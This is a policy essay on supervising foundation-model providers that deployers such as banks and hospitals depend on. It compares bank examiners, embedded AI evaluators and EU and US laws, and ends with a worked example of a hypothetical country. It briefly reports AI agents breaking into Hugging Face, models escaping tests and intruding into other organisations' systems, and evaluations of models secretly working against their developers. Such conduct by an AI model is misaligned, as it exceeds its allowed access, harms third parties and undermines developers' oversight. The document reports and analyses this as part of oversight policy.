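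In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank regulators examine a supplier's work for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly examine the largest suppliers, rate them from 1 to 5 and share the reports with banks that use them. A small bank can therefore read the results of an inspection it could not have carried out itself. The law would probably cover a model that screens a bank's payments.

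Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, have found basic weaknesses in these examinations. In 2017 the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended that the agency remind banks to report new suppliers and that it regularly update the list of suppliers to examine. This suggests the Federal Reserve did not reliably know which companies to examine. In 2023, about 60 years after Congress passed the law, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had no goals or measures for judging whether its examinations of regional suppliers were effective.

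### How supervision goes wrong

A company knows more about itself than its supervisors do, even if they work in its offices. In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on derivatives trades in London. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, but a Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had left the trading unit's results out of some of the reports it sent them.

Supervisors can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not done enough to make the bank act.

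Examiners may go easy on a company that could later hire them. The evidence from banking is mixed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks hired them for their knowledge of the rules rather than to reward leniency. Even so, a regulator that keeps losing its best engineers will do worse inspections, and AI companies pay far more than governments.

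Suppliers can also meet duties in their documents without being able to carry them out. The FDIC's inspector general reviewed 48 contracts between banks and technology suppliers in 2017 and found that they typically left the suppliers' responsibilities for continuity and incidents unclear. A supervisor learns more by watching a provider's staff restore an old version of a model than by reading their plan for doing so.

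Customers may become less careful because a regulator is watching their supplier. The FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation, and that financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. UK rules also forbid suppliers from implying that designation means approval. Regulators could check whether customers have understood this by comparing how many tested an exit plan before and after their supplier was designated.

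### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited bank supervisors as a precedent.

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, now have office space and company computers at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in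 advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The AI newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

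Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Apollo, one of the assessors, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators, which may make other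 employees reluctant to talk.

METR separately reviewed Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could help others develop AI faster (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

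METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The redactions left readers unable to check much of the reasoning.

| | US bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
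|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement, with fixed exclusions | Agreement on a particular subject |
| Publication | Findings normally stay secret | No company veto, narrow redactions | Varies, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Can order changes | The regulator can | No | No |

Unlike bank regulators, who have legal power but keep most of their examiners' findings secret, the evaluators can publish but cannot make a company do anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a real check because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Money is a smaller problem, because METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them (METR's *How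 we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). METR says it also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But access to Anthropic's internal data would be hard to replace, which gives Anthropic some influence over METR.

Six people are also very few for a company of this size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. A regulator that used AI agents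 this way would need to check samples by hand and should avoid relying only on a model from the company under investigation.

The evaluators also lack the established measures that bank examiners use. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it may be too early to talk about auditing that risk. Outages, notice periods and waiting times are much easier to measure, but the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do not focus on them. A regulator could still copy the best parts of METR's terms, such as on-site work and narrow redactions, and give its own inspectors a legal right to them.

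### An industry body under government supervision

Governments that struggle to hire AI experts could leave part of the supervision to the industry. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees.

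Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require AI developers above set thresholds for measures such as revenue or computing power to join an industry body. The body would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes every major developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, which would also include independent directors approved by the agency. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them. Major rules would need the agency's approval within months. If a developer released a model without completing the required tests, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer.

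Thomas expects this to stop competitors from cutting back on safety, because they would all have to meet the same standard. The body could also pay market salaries and borrow researchers from its members.

The obvious objection is that the members would police themselves. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers' own association was responsible for policing them, and the SEC later required it to include more outsiders on its board. Thomas replies that companies can capture any regulator, that they already influence policy through lobbying the public can't see, and that a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. But Thomas acknowledges that a body with so few members would concentrate power and need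 strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

The plan targets catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, which all members have some interest in preventing. It would work less well for duties that protect deployers, because every provider would benefit from a short notice period or a lenient definition of an outage, and deployers would have no guaranteed seats on the board. An industry body could reasonably develop testing methods and a standard format for incident reports, but a government regulator should decide disputes about refusals, prices and retired versions.

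### How to evaluate a duty

The FCA says UK regulators plan to evaluate how well their oversight of critical third parties works. They should choose the measures before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever figure happened to improve. Each duty needs one main measure that reflects what happens to customers.

| Duty | Main measure | Figure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
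| Keep the service running | Hours critical services spend beyond their agreed limits | Number of recovery tests completed |
| Let customers switch | Share of switching requests completed | Number of migration tools |
| Serve customers equally | Gap in failure rates between the provider's own product and outside customers | Number of complaints |
| Give notice of retirement | Share of critical deployers with an approved replacement on the last day | Average notice in days |

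The evaluation also needs a comparison group. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents in the EU in 2025, or 0.18 per financial firm. Almost a third started with an outside party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026), or about one such incident for every 17 firms. These figures provide a baseline, but a fall in 2026 would not prove that oversight worked, because suppliers might have had fewer failures by chance or firms might have classified fewer incidents as major.

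The American cap on debit card fees exempted small banks, so they could serve as a comparison group. Smaller suppliers of foundation models differ too much from the designated ones to serve that purpose. A regulator can instead introduce a duty at some services before others, choosing the order at random, and compare the results.

Reports of near-misses are useful because serious failures are rare. American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA since 1976, and those who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. For a model provider, a near-miss could be a backup that fails during a test or a faulty update that engineers catch before release. Reports will probably increase at first as staff get used to making them, so an early rise does not mean the service is getting worse.

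Suppose a regulator wants to require providers to test the handover to a backup at full load every quarter. It draws lots to choose 30 of the providers' 60 critical services to start testing now, and the other 30 start later. The main measure is the number of disruptions longer than an hour.

| | Year before | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Services that test | 120 | 84 |
| Services that start later | 120 | 114 |

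Disruptions fell by 30% in the first group and 5% in the second. The tests reduced disruptions by an estimated 26%, since (84/120) ÷ (114/120) = 0.74.

With so few disruptions, chance could explain the difference. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is roughly √(1/84 + 1/120 + 1/114 + 1/120) = 0.19, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 50% fewer disruptions to 8% more. If the regulator collected data for two years before and two years after the start, and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 44% and 4% fewer. The regulator therefore needs to plan for two years from the beginning. It could exclude any service too important to wait (such as payment screening at the largest banks) from the draw and have it start testing at once.

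The calculation assumes that disruptions happen independently. If one cloud failure stops ten services, it should count as one event, and the real interval will be wider. Engineers may also apply what they learn from a test to services that have not started testing, which would make the duty look less effective than it is. Assigning services that share a backup as a group would reduce both problems.

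Failed handover tests would give the regulator earlier evidence. If nine of the first 30 handovers fail and three of 30 fail a year later, the backups have probably improved, unless the provider has made the tests easier. The regulator should set the test load in advance and send inspectors to some tests chosen at random.

Suppose the tests cost providers $20 million a year in staff and spare chips, and cost customers another $10 million to take part. In the example, the tests prevented about 30 disruptions in the first year, so preventing each one cost about $1 million. The tests are worth that if a typical disruption costs critical customers more than $1 million. The regulator should state in advance what result would make it change the duty. For example, if the tests prevented only ten disruptions a year, at a cost of $3 million each, it could require them annually instead of quarterly.

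## Assembling a regime for foundation-model providers

The EU and several American states already regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. Their laws are mainly meant to stop a model from causing a catastrophe, and do little for the deployers that depend on it. But governments could also use the thresholds, reporting channels and staff put in place under these laws to deal with that dependence.

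### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act calls a foundation model a general-purpose AI model. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under the main test in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, that figure is under review.

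The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the model's reach as one ground, and the law presumes reach to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This is a crude measure of dependence, since a business that never uses its account counts as much as a bank that uses the model to screen payments. Designation on this ground brings only safety duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that the provider must test the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

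The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue, 3% is about $1.4 billion, six times the maximum penalty under DORA.

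The AI Office has used these powers cautiously so far. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with providers as its first choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other covered copyright and training data.

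Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, because their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

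The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, so the states have acted first. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

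A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would impose similar duties nationally. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft package it came from would also override for three years state laws on how companies build models. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both houses. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the states to move faster than Congress.

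These laws leave most of the five harms from dependence uncovered:

- **The service stops.** None of the laws limits how long a model may be unavailable. The AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is also irreversible, so a three-hour outage would rarely qualify.
- **Customers are locked in.** Deployers in the EU get documentation, which helps them understand the model they have, but no help in moving to another.
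- **A rival is refused, or prices are excessive.** The laws do not address either harm. The AI Office has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model, but only for breaches of the duties described above. In the EU, a company in Windsurf's position could complain about missing documents but not about five days' notice.
- **Supply is cut.** No provider has to plan for its own insolvency, and enforcement could itself cause a cut-off. If the AI Office withdrew a dangerous model, every European deployer would lose it, and the Act guarantees them no time to move.

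The laws do more about a flaw that many deployers share, because providers have to look for security holes and ways to misuse the model. But a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% on one bank's payments would hardly count as a systemic risk.

### Regulating the company

The AI Act's extra duties depend on a model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should instead apply to the large companies that develop it. Ball later joined the White House science office.

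Their case begins with a California bill, SB 1047, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by computing for longer after each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training computation is also hard to count, because a law must specify whether to include failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used for artificial data, but another jurisdiction could decide differently, leaving the same model covered in one place and not in the other.

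Rules that apply to each use of AI, by contrast, reach too many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill that required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect decisions such as hiring. Read literally, it might have made an employer write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about defects that arose in training.

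Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. As an illustration, they suggest that the regime cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but banking law already treats companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the approach would miss dangerous models from smaller developers if such models became cheap to build.

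Much of this reasoning also applies to dependence. Outages often start in billing, login or usage-limit systems, which belong to the company rather than to any model. A company's designation also remains valid when the company replaces its models a few months later.

Their spending threshold is less suitable. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on research but sells nothing has no deployers to protect, while a company that spends $50 million adapting an open-weight model could run the triage software in half of a country's hospitals. A regime meant to address dependence should designate companies based on who relies on them, then limit most duties to the services that matter, as the UK does for suppliers to the financial sector. Some duties would still have to refer to individual model versions, because deployers need notice before one is withdrawn.

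### Choosing a legal route

A government could extend financial oversight to model providers, write a resilience law for all critical sectors, use competition law, or create a regulator like those for water and electricity. It could also decide that ordinary contracts and antitrust law are enough. The times in the table are estimates based on experience with cloud and payments.

| Route | Harms covered | Time until duties apply | Legal basis | Main cost |
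|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial oversight | Outages, in finance only | 6 to 18 months | Exists in the UK and EU | Tests and examiners |
| Cross-sector resilience law | Outages and cut-offs | 3 to 5 years | Usually a new law | Coordination between ministries |
| Competition law | Lock-in and refusals | 18 months to 5 years | Exists in part | Investigations and court cases |
| Utility-style regulator | All five, including prices | 5 years or more | New law and agency | Large staff, risk of wrong prices |
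| No special regime | Whatever contracts cover | None needed | Exists | Deployers bear the losses |

Financial oversight is the quickest route because the UK Treasury and the European authorities could designate a model provider under existing law. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended designating the major AI providers. If a bank's tests led a provider to repair a weak backup, its other customers would benefit too. But a recovery time that suits a bank may be too long for a hospital.

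**A cross-sector resilience law** would close this gap. The nearest US proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for security baselines. In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill to let regulators in sectors such as energy, transport and health designate critical suppliers. The main practical difficulty is expertise. If finance, health, energy and transport regulators each hired a team as large as the AI Office's evaluation unit, a country would need 144 specialists. One central team that tests providers for all four would be cheaper and spare providers from repeating the same test.

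**Competition law** covers every sector but deals mainly with switching and access. In the United States, Narechania and Sitaraman support this approach, as do Ramzanali and Rajan, though the rules they propose go well beyond existing antitrust law. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the Commission could now designate ChatGPT as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act because it has classified the service as a search engine. Designation could help companies that depend on ChatGPT to reach consumers, but it probably wouldn't help a bank that buys access to OpenAI's API.

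**A utility-style regulator**, which Vipra and Korinek raised as a possibility for the most advanced models, could deal with all five harms, but it would be the slowest and most expensive option. The US federal energy regulator employs roughly 1,500 people, and a government would have little reason to create an agency of that size unless it needed to impose general price caps.

**Having no special regime** is close to current American policy. The Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, according to Tam, although that policy concerns safety more than dependence. A large bank can negotiate notice periods and a right to audit, and it knows its own needs better than a regulator does. Contracts work less well for small customers, and even large ones usually get modest compensation. Cloud contracts often refund about 10% of the monthly fee after an outage. The bank in the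 earlier example pays $30,000 a month for its model, so it would get back $3,000, however many payments had stopped. The outage would also harm the shops and customers waiting for those payments, who have no contract with the provider.

A government could combine these routes by extending financial oversight first, using its own purchasing contracts to protect public services, and reserving competition law for a provider that has shown market power.

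### Finding out more first

Whichever route a government chooses, it needs to know which models companies use and whether the providers can pay their bills. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with a national authority. They would disclose in confidence how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran, and what they know about a model's abilities and risks, but they would not have to meet any particular standard. Hadfield first made the proposal in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, on the principle that "you can't regulate what you can't see."

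Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties. If the registry also kept a record of each check, the authority would learn which buyers depend on which models, including banks that buy through a cloud company. Hadfield does not propose this use, but it would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on dependence.

Suspending a registration would force buyers to stop using the model. That could be valuable if the model proved dangerous, but it would also create a new way for many services to fail at once. Hadfield suggests that software might check the registry each time it calls a model. If the registry were available 99.9% of the time and every failed check blocked the request, deployers would lose nearly nine hours of service a year. A safer design would let them rely on the last successful check for a few days, unless the authority sent an emergency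 order.

Financial disclosure would help with a different danger, a provider's insolvency. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's computing contracts comes from its filing to sell shares to the public. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, wants large AI companies that stay private to disclose similar information. American law already requires some private companies to publish audited accounts, generally those with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not qualify as accredited investors. Most employee shareholders do not count toward these thresholds. A company with 200 institutional investors can therefore be worth $500 billion without having to publish accounts.

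Moini would add triggers based on measures such as revenue or valuation. Companies that met one would publish the same reports as listed companies without having to list their shares. According to the newsletter, this needs no new statute, but the thresholds are in the Securities Exchange Act itself, so Congress would probably have to amend it. To be useful to deployers, the reports would also need to state how long the company could keep its API running if investors stopped funding it.

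### Acting now or waiting

One argument for waiting is that duties could protect today's leaders. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $46 billion, but 10% for a newcomer that earns $200 million. A high threshold exempts the newcomer, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage of regulating only the largest spenders. Even so, banks may prefer a designated supplier because they see oversight as assurance, and a growing company may avoid taking on the critical customer that would bring it under the rules. An authority could reduce both effects by letting smaller providers take the same tests voluntarily and by phasing in duties as they grow.

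The market may also change before the duties take effect, as it did when OpenAI lost its early lead. This is a good reason to make designations expire but a weaker reason not to designate suppliers at all, because a bank that needs nine months to switch models gets little help from a competitor's better one in the meantime.

Opponents of regulation can also argue that deployers could switch to open-weight models. For many tasks they could, but only if they have the computers to run the model and have tested it on their own work. An authority can check this by asking critical deployers to run on an open-weight model for a day. If they can, most duties on the closed provider are unnecessary.

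The main reason to act early is that dependence grows with every product built on a model. The bank in the earlier example would pay about $340,000 to move 12 tasks. If it added 12 similar tasks a year and shared none of the work between them, leaving after five years would cost about $1.7 million. A rule that made the bank keep reusable test cases would cost far less in the first year than in the fifth.

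Supply failures have already happened, including the outages of September 2026 and Windsurf's loss of access to Claude. A hospital whose triage system stops has less time and fewer engineers than the US Defense Department had when it replaced Claude, so the department's experience is weak evidence for sceptics who argue that customers can cope.

How a regulator begins may also affect what it can do later. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI as saying that the first three to six months of enforcement would "set the tone for years." That is a reason to use existing powers promptly, though an early mistake could also have lasting effects.

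The two sides disagree less about duties that are cheap and easy to reverse. Outage reports, a map of critical users and a minimum notice period would be useful even if the market changed completely. The case for waiting is stronger for equal-treatment duties and strongest for price controls.

### Three providers in one country

Suppose a country of 20 million people, outside the EU, has 12 large banks and 60 public hospitals. Its financial regulators have powers like those of UK regulators, and it has an ordinary competition authority but no cross-sector resilience law. Three foreign companies supply most of its foundation models. All the names and figures are invented.

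| | Heron | Plover | Dunlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks using it to screen payments | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospitals using it for triage | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Local software companies building on it | 30 | 15 | 600 |
| Products that compete with its deployers | None | None | Coding and customer-service tools |
| Time critical users need to switch | 9 months | 6 months | 2 weeks |

Dunlin has the most customers, but Heron and Plover appear more critical in a drill. The authorities ask each bank and hospital to work for a day as if its provider had failed. Five of the seven banks that use Heron exceed their four-hour limit for stopped payments. At 31 of the 40 hospitals that use Plover, patients' waits become dangerously long after two hours. The bank that uses Dunlin switches to another model within an hour.

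Heron should come under financial oversight. It would have to map its payment-screening service, test its backups at full load, report outages and changes in accuracy, and give 12 months' notice before withdrawing a version or raising its price. The slowest bank needs nine months. Heron would also have to set aside enough money inside the country to keep the service running for nine months if Heron failed, which would be €18 million if the service costs €2 million a month to run. An access duty would serve no purpose, because Heron does not compete with its deployers.

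The authorities would lift these duties, apart from outage reporting, once all seven banks had stayed within their limits in two consecutive annual drills with Heron offline. Meeting this condition depends on the banks, which might be content to leave the work to Heron. The regulators should therefore set each bank a two-year deadline to prepare a backup.

Plover is outside the financial regulators' remit, but the government pays for the hospitals' software and can put duties into its next contract. All 40 hospitals buy through one software company, which would have to obtain matching promises from Plover. The contract would require outage reports within an hour and 12 months' notice of withdrawals and price rises. It would also grant a right to audit and permission to use past cases to test another model.

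The hospitals also need a second model. An open-weight model run on computers inside the country would be the best choice, because neither Plover nor a foreign government could switch it off. Separate tests would cost €50,000 per hospital, or €2 million in total. One shared test for €50,000 and a €5,000 local check at each hospital would cost €250,000 in total. The government could drop the special terms once the second model had handled a full day's triage at every hospital twice within 12 months.

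**Dunlin** has few critical users, so it needs only a duty to report outages. A separate problem is that some of the 600 companies that build on its model compete with its own tools. Last year Dunlin raised the price of an unchanged version by 10% and lost 6% of its volume. With a 60% margin, the rise was profitable because the loss was below the break-even level of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60), or about 14%. Its deployers could switch in two weeks, but many stayed because their users wanted the best coding model.

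This is good evidence of market power, though a single price rise may not convince a court. The competition authority should open an investigation and, in the meantime, ask Dunlin to put 90 days' notice of any cut-off into its contracts, with an exception for serious safety risks. If the investigation confirmed that Dunlin has market power, Dunlin would have to offer competitors the same model versions its own tools use, on the same day those tools get them. The authority would lift this duty if Dunlin sold those tools, or if a later price rise lost it enough volume to make the rise unprofitable.

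None of the three providers needs a price cap. Heron and Plover have power mainly over customers who have already built on their models, and the notice period gives those customers time to leave. Dunlin's deployers would gain more from a competing model than from a price cap based on a regulator's estimate of Dunlin's training costs.

A mid-sized country also has to consider whether a provider would rather leave than comply. If Heron earned €80 million a year there and the duties cost €5 million, it would probably stay. It might leave if it had to retrain its model for that country alone. The country can keep the cost down by accepting the tests and reports that Heron already prepares for larger regulators, and adding only what its own banks need.

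Every designation should expire after three years unless the authority renews it with new evidence. By then the hospitals might have moved from Plover to Heron, which would make Heron critical to both payments and health care. Two authorities would then be testing the same systems under different rules, so a single cross-sector law would be much easier to justify.
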